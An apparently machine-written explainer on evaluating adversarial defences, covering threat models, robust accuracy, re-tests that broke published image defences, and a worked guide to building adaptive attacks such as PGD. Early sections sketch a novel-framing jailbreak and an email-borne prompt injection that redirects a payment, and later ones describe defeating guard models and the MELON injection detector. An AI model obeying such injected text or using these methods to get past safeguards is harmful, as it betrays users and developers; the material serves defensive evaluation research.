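# How to evaluate defences against adversarial attacks on AI systems

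## What a defence claims and what a test of it can show

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make an AI system fail by choosing its input. A defence is any measure meant to keep the system behaving correctly on such inputs. Research on both began with spam filters and image classifiers and has moved to the language models behind chatbots and software agents.

Testing a defence is harder than testing an ordinary model. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is an average, and a few thousand random samples estimate it well. A defence concerns the worst case, which random samples mostly miss, so the tester has to choose inputs deliberately, as an adversary does. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion, where a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

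### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, cites an experiment in which researchers fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Most researchers instead change an image's pixel values directly. Formally, take an image x with true label y, a classifier f and a measure of distance D. An adversarial example is an image x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε, for some small ε, and f(x′) ≠ y. The bound ε keeps the correct label the same. Without it, an attacker could repaint a cat as a dog, and the classifier would be right to stop labelling it a cat.

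A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output its developer forbids. For example, a model refuses to answer a direct question, so the user asks for a scene in a novel that includes the same information, and the model writes it.

Prompt injection involves a third party. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to read their email and pay a bill, and one of the emails contains text telling the assistant to change the recipient of the transfer. If the assistant obeys, the user loses the money. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it reads through the same channel. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from instructions that the user types in. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) drops "indirect" and uses "prompt injection" for an outsider working against the user and "jailbreak" for a user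 working against the developer.

### Kinds of defence

The oldest approach that still commands respect is to train the model on attacks. In adversarial training the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write it as a game between two optimisers. The attacker picks the permitted change δ that maximises the loss ℓ (the model's error on an input), and the developer picks the weights θ that minimise the result, averaged over the training data:

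min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Developers of language models do something looser when they fine-tune a model on jailbreaks or injections that they have collected or generated.

Other defences alter the input before the model sees it. An image defence may try to remove the attack by removing noise from the image. A language-model defence may paraphrase the prompt or put markers around the text that the model should trust.

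A detector leaves the model unchanged and is designed to recognise attacks. For language models, the usual detector is a guard model, a separate model that blocks prompts or responses it classifies as harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for instance, the guard models protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet were fine-tuned versions of the same model.

Developers also combine these measures. The members of a combined defence may be classifiers that vote on an answer or safeguards that an input must pass in sequence.

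Defences can also make a system less useful in normal operation. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and guard models produce false refusals, in which the system blocks or declines harmless requests. A chatbot that refuses every request is safe but useless, so a claim of robustness means little without a report of how well the system performs when nobody is attacking it.

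### The threat model

Nobody can test the claim "our classifier is robust" unless it states the limits on the attacker. If there are no limits, the claim is false, because an attacker who may rewrite the model's weights always wins. If the limits are unstated, whoever makes the claim can dismiss any successful attack as out of bounds. Carlini and colleagues treat this as a question of falsifiability and count the threat model as part of the defence. A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker may change.

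An attacker's goal may be to make a classifier give any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Targeted attacks are harder, so robustness to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim. Some errors may not matter. For example, someone who writes malware wants a filter to pass it as harmless, and gains nothing if the filter flags a harmless program as malicious.

*Knowledge* covers both what the attacker can observe in the running system and what the attacker knows of its design. An attacker can have one without the other, and both are discussed in more detail below.

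For images, the changes an attacker may make are usually limited to a maximum change per pixel, called an ℓ∞ bound. In other fields the size of the change doesn't matter. A disguised malicious program, for example, may look nothing like the original as long as it still does its damage. For prompt injection, the natural limit is on where the attacker can write. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the attacker may write anything into the material that the agent reads but cannot change the user's request, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the model's weights.

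*Budget.* Carlini and colleagues mention a limit on queries under the attacker's knowledge, but budget deserves its own heading because tests of language models measure it in very different units. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, allows the attacker 200 evaluations per test case. The research organisation FAR.AI measures budget in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions to see what a reliable jailbreak would cost. For two of them, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was under $300 each.

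Nasr and colleagues prefer not to limit the attacker's computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works. They argue that if a cluster of graphics processors can break a defence in 24 hours, it is not secure in the cryptographic sense. That seems right for a research claim. The operator of a public chatbot may still care whether a jailbreak costs $300 or $300,000, and can specify the attacker's budget in the claim if there is some reason to think that the attackers in question will not exceed it.

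The table gives two complete threat models. The image column describes the standard research setting. The chatbot column is an illustration modelled on the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* and its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

| | Image classifier | Chatbot with a guard model |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Any wrong label on a test image | One prompting strategy that draws detailed answers to all eight forbidden target questions |
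| **Knowledge** | Architecture, weights and code of the classifier and its defence; the distribution of any randomness, though not the individual draws | The design of the chatbot and the guard model; from the running system, only the final reply or refusal |
| **Permitted changes** | Each colour value of each pixel, by at most 8/255 | Any text, over any number of turns; no fine-tuning, and no writing the opening of the model's reply for it |
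| **Budget** | No fixed limit: the search goes on until further steps stop helping | 5,000 hours of work by skilled people, through the public interface |
| **Success** | The label differs from the true one | Each answer earns at least half the score that the same model earns without safeguards, on a rubric written beforehand |

The figure 8/255 comes from the way computers store images. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8. Many papers give this limit as about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered picture looks the same as the original to a person.

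The chatbot's budget is roughly the effort behind the first of those tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* offered a public bounty for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works across a whole set of target questions, in that case ten on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The mean estimate of the time participants spent is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Because the claim covers only universal jailbreaks, a strategy that worked on seven of the eight questions in the table would not refute it, though it might still worry the developer.

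The image column is much more precise than the other. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that image researchers had a numerical limit on the attacker and a success criterion that a computer can check, whereas someone attacking a language model may type anything, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. The weakness of the image column is that few real attackers would keep to a limit of 8/255. Carlini and colleagues admit this, but defend the setting because a model that fails under such a tight limit will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones. Withstanding attacks under the tight limit, however, does not show that a model would withstand less restricted attacks.

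### What the attacker can see, and what the attacker knows

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which give the direction to change each pixel to most increase the model's error. With black-box access and scores, the attacker can only submit inputs, but sees the model's probabilities and can use them to check whether the last change helped. With the most restricted access, the attacker sees only the final output, a label or a piece of text. NIST adds "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

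Restricting access to a model's weights protects it less than one might expect. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers without the weights can also often develop an attack on a similar model and use it against the target. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a defence that withstands any white-box attack also withstands any black-box attack. Passing a test that uses only queries does not guarantee that a defence will withstand white-box attacks.

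The tester assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, even where the attacker has only black-box access. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Much the same reasoning applies to AI, because many people know how a system works, some of them will reveal it, and a company cannot replace its whole design as quickly as it could replace a key. The attacker in *AttriGuard*, for example, gets a written description of the defence and can see which of the agent's actions it blocked, but sees nothing inside the model.

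Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a secret if the defender can replace it easily and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input satisfy both conditions. A single random vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows roughly what the output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector.

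Nasr and colleagues measured how much one such secret protected a defence. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs an agent a second time with a hidden dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. Their automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this mechanism, and 95% of the time with a full description of it. Secrecy therefore gave some protection, and NIST lists limits on public information among the measures that may make attacks harder. An operator can reasonably keep quiet about a guard model, but an evaluation should not count the protection that secrecy provides as robustness of the model itself.

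This assumption separates two kinds of test. A static attack is fixed in advance without regard to the defence, such as a published list of jailbreaks. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, by a tester who knows how it works. Static attacks are useful for comparing defences on equal terms, but they provide little evidence of security. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of defences in sequence, uses the same static attacks to compare every variant, and separate adaptive attacks to learn how well a given sequence withstands an attacker who knows it. Carlini and Wagner once tested defences against an attacker who did not know they were there, solely to show that some failed even then. They later regretted not making that purpose explicit, and asked other researchers to stop citing their paper in support of such tests.

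### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempted targets on which the attacker gets the forbidden result. For a chatbot, the targets are forbidden requests. For an agent, they are usually runs in which the attacker has planted an instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out.

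Robust accuracy and attack success rate often don't add up to 100%, because they can have different denominators. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right before any attack, and the attack turns 540 of those 900 into errors. Robust accuracy is 360 out of 1,000, or 36%. If the tester attacked only the images that the classifier originally got right, the attack success rate is 540 out of 900, or 60%. Papers differ on whether an image that the model already got wrong counts as an adversarial example, so a reader has to check this before comparing two papers.

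Attack success rate also depends on a grader, the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues note that many automated graders count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even when the answer is harmless. Graders also miss successful attacks when an attack that fools the guard model fools the grader too.

### Why failed attacks prove so little

Athalye and colleagues point out that a critic needs only one working attack to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Nobody can run every attack, so, as Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can at most fail to prove that the defence is broken.

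For robust accuracy the asymmetry takes an exact form. Call an input safe if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted change. The true robust accuracy R is the share of test inputs that are safe. A real attack A tries only some of the permitted changes, and the tester records R_A, the share of inputs on which A found no error. Every safe input survives A, because it survives everything, but some inputs survive A only because A did not search well enough. Hence

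R ≤ R_A

and the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. A better attack can push it down, and no attack can push it up. An attack success rate is, by the same argument, a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. A lower bound on R itself has to come from a mathematical proof, which researchers can supply only for some models and small changes.

An upper bound on robust accuracy can be correct but uninformative if the attack used to measure it is too weak. SABRE, a defence accepted at a leading security conference in 2024, had a reported attack success rate of 11% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at a limit of 8/255. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that one line of the evaluation code weakened the attack by replacing a useful gradient with a much worse one. When he removed that line, robust accuracy fell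 to 0%.

An attack can always fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak, so a failed attack is evidence for the defence only to the extent that the tester can rule out a weak attack. When FAR.AI reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", it meant that its testers did not get a reliable jailbreak with the methods and money they used in July 2026. The two defence failures in the same test are much firmer findings.

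What a successful attack refutes depends on the wording of the claim. If a developer claims that no universal jailbreak exists within a given budget, finding one within that budget refutes the claim. If a paper claims 60% robust accuracy for an image defence, one misclassified image does not refute it, and the critic needs an attack that brings accuracy below 60%. The attack must also stay within the stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that promises robustness up to a certain limit under one measure of distance. An attack that stays small under a different measure may be useful to know about, but it does not break the defence. A successful break refutes the claim but leaves open whether the underlying idea could work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about the defences it defeats,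 noting that some of their techniques might still improve robustness in another form.

### Fixing the claim before the test

If one successful attack can refute a claim, a defence's developers will be tempted to adjust the claim. They may do so in good faith, because after months of work it is easy to decide that the attack was unrealistic or that the question it got the model to answer was badly chosen. The remedy is to write down the claim, the test data and the success criterion before anyone attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process in which developers first state what their safeguards must prevent, preferably with the threat actors and assumptions they have in mind, and only then collect evidence.

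The SABRE paper described its defence as almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. According to Carlini, its authors later told him that they had meant the defence to resist only the attacks in the paper, not future ones, which is a different claim and hardly worth making.

The data need to be fixed in advance because a tester who chooses the images or the forbidden questions afterwards can choose the ones that came out well. Fixing the success criterion in advance is even more important when the output is text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* first runs the model without safeguards to establish how detailed a useful answer would be, then requires each candidate jailbreak to reach half of that score. The version of the system also needs to be specified, since companies often update their models without notice, and a rate measured in March may apply to a system that no longer exists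 in May.

Researchers will repair a defence that has failed, and they should, but the repaired version is a new defence, and the old attack was adapted only to the old one. SABRE went through several rounds of this in about a month. After the first break, the second version added a step that rounded the pixel values, written so that the gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. Carlini got past it by inserting one function call. The third version rounded in a different way, which made the gradient zero everywhere, and appeared to reach 90% robust accuracy. Carlini switched the rounding off while searching for attacks, switched it back on to score them, and measured 0%. The fourth version dropped the rounding. The standard attack now raised the model's accuracy to 100%, so he reversed the direction of its steps and brought accuracy down to 4%.

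Each repair dealt with the attack that had prompted it, but none made the classifier robust. Rerunning the old attack on a repaired defence is still worth doing, because it takes little effort and will catch a repair that did not work at all. Testing the new version properly also requires studying it afresh and designing an attack for it. Tramèr and colleagues found published evaluations in which researchers had skipped this step and reused an "adaptive" attack from an earlier paper without considering what would have to change for their own defence.

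## How published defences failed when tested again

Since 2017 a small group of researchers, nearly always including Nicholas Carlini, has attacked published defences again, and most of them failed. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective. How the researchers chose which defences to attack matters, because testing only weak ones would reveal little about the rest.

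### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017 many researchers had stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the subject. Choosing the first seven papers left them little room to pick easy targets. They could not get code for seven of the ten detectors, even after asking for it, so they had to rebuild those seven.

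They tested the detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know that the detector existed. The second knew everything about it, including its parameters. The third knew what kind of detector it was and how its developers had trained it, but had to develop the attack on a copy trained on different data. All three used a strong attack that uses gradients to find the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, so they mainly measured how much more the attacker had to change an image when the detector was present.

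Six of the ten defences did much worse than their authors had believed, even against the attacker who did not know about them. One, which examines the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples made with simple older attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and it also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

None of the ten withstood the attacker with full knowledge. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector gave the classifier an extra label for adversarial inputs. It caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, when the attacker didn't know about it. The attacker with full knowledge succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended model.

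Another detector relied on a quirk of MNIST images, whose border pixels are almost always exactly zero. Ordinary attacks change those pixels. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the same method found no difference between natural and adversarial images.

The most successful detector ran the classifier many times with random units switched off and flagged any input for which the answers varied. It caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly strong defence. Instead, they worked out why the attack had failed, changed its loss function and fooled the detector 98% of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 images had to be about five times larger than before, but were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that was not completely broken.

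### Nine defences from one conference, 2018

Athalye and colleagues started with the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They excluded two with mathematical proofs and one whose authors claimed only black-box robustness. The remaining nine included a detection method that had not been proposed as a defence. The team attacked each of the nine within the threat model its authors had chosen.

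Seven of the nine defences relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

| Defence | What it does | Images | Limit on the change | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
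| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from an input's distance to its neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units in the network | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the size and position of the image at random | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
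| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from a generative model | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on attacks against itself | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on attacks against an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

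The ℓ2 figures are the root-mean-square change over all pixels. The rows cannot be ranked against each other, because ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is much harder to classify than the other two datasets. For instance, Defense-GAN's 55% on handwritten digits is not a better result than 47% on CIFAR-10.

The original papers had reported much higher figures for most of the broken defences. Thermometer encoding had scored 50%, the best input transformations over 60%, PixelDefend 46%, and random resizing 32.8% under the strongest attack tried in the original paper. Two papers had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it. The random resizing paper called it "computationally impossible", and the PixelDefend paper argued that attacking the whole system would take too much computation and that the gradients would vanish. Attacks on the full system later broke both defences.

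The two defences whose claims survived were both forms of adversarial training, and their authors had already tested them with a strong attack. Their accuracy under attack was still low. One kept 47% accuracy, so it failed on more than half of its test images. The other, cascade adversarial training, kept only 15% at half the usual limit, close to the 16% its authors had claimed.

Later that year, Athalye and Carlini attacked the two white-box defences presented at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference (*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2018). They used existing techniques to reduce the accuracy of both defended models to 0% on ImageNet, with a tighter limit on changes to each image than the original papers had set.

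### Thirteen defences, mostly with adaptive tests, 2020

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They wanted to know whether the defences had also become robust.

The researchers chose thirteen defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. Each had passed peer review and illustrated a different idea. They reported on every defence they initially selected, without dropping any that proved hard to break. They broke all thirteen, and twelve of the thirteen teams that had proposed the defences replied and confirmed that the results were accurate.

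"Nearly all" slightly overstates the share in this sample, since three of the thirteen defences had no adaptive evaluation, according to the paper's own case notes. Most of the others had one, but those evaluations missed attacks that needed no new techniques. The table gives the results that are easiest to compare, all on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Limit (ℓ∞) | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy in the re-test |
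|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 0.031 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 0.031 | about 57% | 44% |
| ME-Net | 0.031 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 0.031 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with a separate classifier | 0.031 | 30% | 11% |
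| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | 0.031 | 55% | 37% |

Accuracy that remains after an attack may not come from the defence. Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images before classifying it, kept 44% accuracy, but the adversarially trained model it was applied to scored 42.5% without any blending. Some defences made adversarial training less effective when combined with it. ME-Net's accuracy was 32%, below the 40% or more that the same kind of model reaches with adversarial training alone, probably because ME-Net was trained against too weak an attack.

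### AI-Guardian, Sabre and later cases

In 2023 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a computer security conference, published a defence called AI-Guardian. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) says he attacked it because a top venue had accepted it and because it was obviously insecure. AI-Guardian's failure is therefore better evidence about peer review than about defences in general.

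AI-Guardian's server pastes a secret pattern over part of each image. The model has learned to give a scrambled label when it sees the pattern, and the server then unscrambles the label. This is meant to stop attackers who do not know the secret from fooling the system. Carlini used the public model and queries to the defended one to recover the pattern, its position and the scrambling. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code, following his instructions in plain English.

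His attack cut robustness from the claimed 98% to 8%, the share of images on which he could not force the particular wrong label he wanted. Ordinary accuracy fell to 0%, and the researchers who proposed the defence acknowledged the break. They had not tried to extract the secret themselves, although the whole defence depended on it. Their paper also reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time when they could change pixels by twice the full range of values. A working attack could not fail that often, because a change that large can turn any image into any other.

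The same conference accepted Sabre a year later. The faulty line in its evaluation code, described above, wrapped Sabre's image-cleaning step in a tool meant for operations that have no usable gradient, although this step already had one. Without the wrapper, accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%, and it dropped to 0% when Carlini raised the number of attack steps from 7 to 100.

A second problem made Sabre look better by comparison. The Sabre paper reported that plain adversarial training kept about 30% accuracy on MNIST, where the established figure is around 90%. Sabre's developers replied that they had trained the comparison model against a 7-step attack instead of the usual 40-step one. They had also understood "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and had left designing an attack on Sabre itself to future work.

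A more promising defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", appeared in 2024. It classifies an image using several noisy copies at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its gradients looked meaningful to people, as those of robust models often do, and it withstood AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the released code in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* and measured 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. Their adaptive attack reduced this to 11%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. They used only 100 test images from each dataset, but the drops are far too large to be explained by the small sample.

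The same problem occurs outside image classification. Nasr and colleagues found similar failures in 2025 when they attacked twelve defences for language models. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes the problem in defences meant to stop people from reconstructing a model's training images. Developers had been testing these defences with fixed attacks at fixed settings, and attacks with simple adaptive changes recovered substantially more private information.

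### The errors that recur

The most common error is to run a fixed set of attacks and treat the length of the list as evidence that the defence works. The ensemble diversity defence, which trains several models to disagree about the wrong answers, was tested against many attacks, but three of the main ones were so similar that if one failed the others probably would too. The detectors of 2017 had a cruder version of the same problem, since many had been tested only against fast, weak attacks. One of these, the fast gradient sign method, was designed to illustrate a property of neural networks, not to be a strong attack.

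Some papers test a defence with an adaptive attack that was designed for a different defence. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels from an image and then rebuilds it. The ME-Net paper used an attack that had broken earlier defences with similar random preprocessing. This attack substitutes a simple gradient for that of the preprocessing step. The paper did not average the gradient over the random deletions, so each step of the attack was fitted to one pattern of missing pixels that would not occur again. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 patterns per step and cut ME-Net's accuracy from 35% to 15%.

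Stopping the search too early is an especially easy mistake to correct. The ensemble diversity paper used 10 steps for its main attacks and reported 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, and with 250 steps 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Repeating the attack three times from different starting points lowered accuracy to 7%, so most of the reported robustness had disappeared before anyone tried a different kind of attack. Using one on the remaining images, and repeating it a few times, reduced accuracy to 0%.

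A subtler error is to give the attack a loss that does not track success. Asymmetrical adversarial training is the best example, because Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that its original evaluation had done everything right. The defence has one detector for each class. In one version, a classifier picks a label, and the detector for that label then accepts or rejects the image. The original attack fooled the classifier first and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But only the detector for the chosen label can reject the image, so the attack could waste its small allowance of changes on a detector that did not affect the result. Targeting one wrong label at a time, along with its detector, reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

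Finally, the code may be wrong. Besides Sabre, another example is the defence based on error-correcting codes, which combines the outputs of many small classifiers. Its implementation applied a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these steps and using a more stable loss reduced accuracy from 57% to under 20%, and a more thorough search reduced it to below 5%.

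Researchers who test defences also make coding errors. The first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues overstated their attack's success because a bug let it change pixels by up to ten times the permitted amount. Stanislav Fort, who co-developed the defence, found the bug. The corrected attack still broke the defence. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images to disk and check them with a separate program.

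### Why the errors recur

Fort's discovery suggests one explanation. He had good reason to look for a mistake that made the attack seem too strong. When developers test their own defence, a mistake that makes the attack too weak improves their results, so they have little reason to look for it. This can happen without dishonesty, because people generally check disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones.

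Reviewers could correct for this, but Carlini argues that they find a claim of near-perfect robustness more tempting than one of marginal improvement. Some may also not know which accuracy figures are plausible. Sabre's paper reported about 93% accuracy even though the attacker was allowed to change each image enough to turn it solid grey. When Carlini gave GPT-4 a screenshot of the paper and a checklist for evaluations, it identified the problem.

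Outside researchers have little reason to retest a published defence, since their peers typically do not regard breaking a single defence as a contribution. Published attack papers therefore tend to break eight or ten at once, and a defence that does not fit into such a group may never be tested again.

Carlini says that breaking a published defence typically takes a few hours and no new ideas, so lack of time does not easily explain why the original evaluations missed the problems. However, that estimate is presumably for an expert, and it applies only if the code runs. For their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues collected 211 papers on varied defences with public code and could get only 46 of them working. Most of the others did not run after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. Their results may still be correct, but few people will check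 them.

Tramèr and colleagues suspect that researchers who propose defences copy old attacks partly because earlier critics published only the attack that finally worked, without explaining how they found it or what they had tried first. Tramèr and colleagues therefore include their failed attempts in their own paper.

### Whether the techniques are worth keeping

Tramèr and colleagues caution that a broken defence may still contain a useful idea, and ME-Net gives this some support. When they removed ME-Net's preprocessing and attacked the classifier alone, they could not get accuracy below 10%, although its developers had trained the classifier in the ordinary way on rebuilt images. That is little robustness, but an ordinary model would have none. Zhang and colleagues add that adversarial training revived an idea that others had tried and wrongly dismissed.

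Researchers often remain hopeful about a technique after the evidence has turned against it. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner thought randomisation was the most promising direction, because switching off random units had made their attacks much harder. A year later, an attack reduced the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning, which works in a very similar way, to 0%. A new version of a broken defence may work, but researchers should at least test it against the attack that broke the previous one. The Sabre team knew that ME-Net, which cleans images in a similar way, had been broken. According to Carlini, they compared Sabre with ME-Net without mentioning this, and did not try a similar attack on Sabre.

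## Building an attack for a particular defence

The attacks in these re-tests mostly combined known techniques. The difficult part was fitting them to each defence, and Tramèr and colleagues describe how they did this for all thirteen they tested.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) describes how to build an attack for a particular defence. The attacker first reads the defence's paper for reasons it might still be vulnerable, then reads the code, because what a program actually computes is often a better guide than the theory behind it. The attacker then forms a hypothesis about the weak point, writes a loss (a number that should rise as the attack gets closer to success), chooses a method of increasing it, and runs the attack. If the attack fails, the attacker finds out why, revises the hypothesis or the loss, and tries again. The paper warns against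 copying an attack from one defence to the next, since for any attack somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. It also argues that no tool can do this work automatically.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence called the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss in two rounds. The defence trains a network to place the images of each class near a fixed target point, and labels a new image by the nearest target. The original tests used cross-entropy, the standard loss for attacks, which depends on the probabilities the model gives each label. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that cross-entropy would not suit a defence trained with a different loss. They looked at the model's logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The highest was near 0 and the others were near −200. Scores that far apart produce probabilities of almost exactly 1 and 0, which hardly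 move when the image changes slightly.

An earlier defence, defensive distillation, had a similar effect. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the inputs to softmax, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and forced a chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images. When Tramèr and colleagues tried dividing the logits of the newer defence by a constant, accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%, so the size of the logits was only part of the problem. Their final attack ignored the probabilities and moved the network's output directly towards the target point of each wrong label in turn. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5%.

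### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on image classifiers increase the loss by following its gradient, which has one slope for each pixel value. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used both to attack models and to train them. If each pixel can change by at most ε, PGD works as follows.

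1. Start at a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Move any pixel that has gone past the limit, or outside the valid range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

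In symbols, the update is

x_(t+1) = Proj( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

where y is the true label. The method climbs the loss, but its name says "descent" because this is the same as descending the negative of the loss.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, a = 0.48 and b = 0.60. The limit is 0.10 and the step is 0.06. Let the loss be the score of the wrong label minus the score of the right one, so that the classifier makes a mistake when the loss is above zero, and suppose that for this toy classifier

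L(a, b) = 10(a − 0.5)(b + 0.2) − 0.6

The slope for a is then 10(b + 0.2), and the slope for b is 10(a − 0.5). To keep the arithmetic short, the attack starts from the original image instead of a random point.

| | a | b | Slope for a | Slope for b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.48 | 0.60 | 8.0 | −0.2 | −0.76 |
| After step 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 7.4 | 0.4 | −0.30 |
| After step 2 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

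Based on the initial slopes, the attacker raises a and lowers b in the first step. The slope for b then becomes positive, so the second step raises b. That step would also take a to 0.60, but the limit for a is 0.58, so the projection moves it back to 0.58. The loss is now above zero, and the classifier gets the image wrong.

The older fast gradient sign method uses the whole allowance in a single step in the first direction. Here it would have ended at a = 0.58 and b = 0.50, where the loss is −0.04 and the label is still correct. The multi-step attack succeeded because it recomputed the gradient along the way.

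Taking the sign of the gradient discards its size, which is useful because the size can vary enormously. The gradient of cross-entropy can be around 1 when a classifier is undecided and 0.00001 or less when it is confident. The attack code for the detector in "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" left out the sign. At a limit of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with a loss whose gradient varies less. According to Tramèr and colleagues, those two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other.

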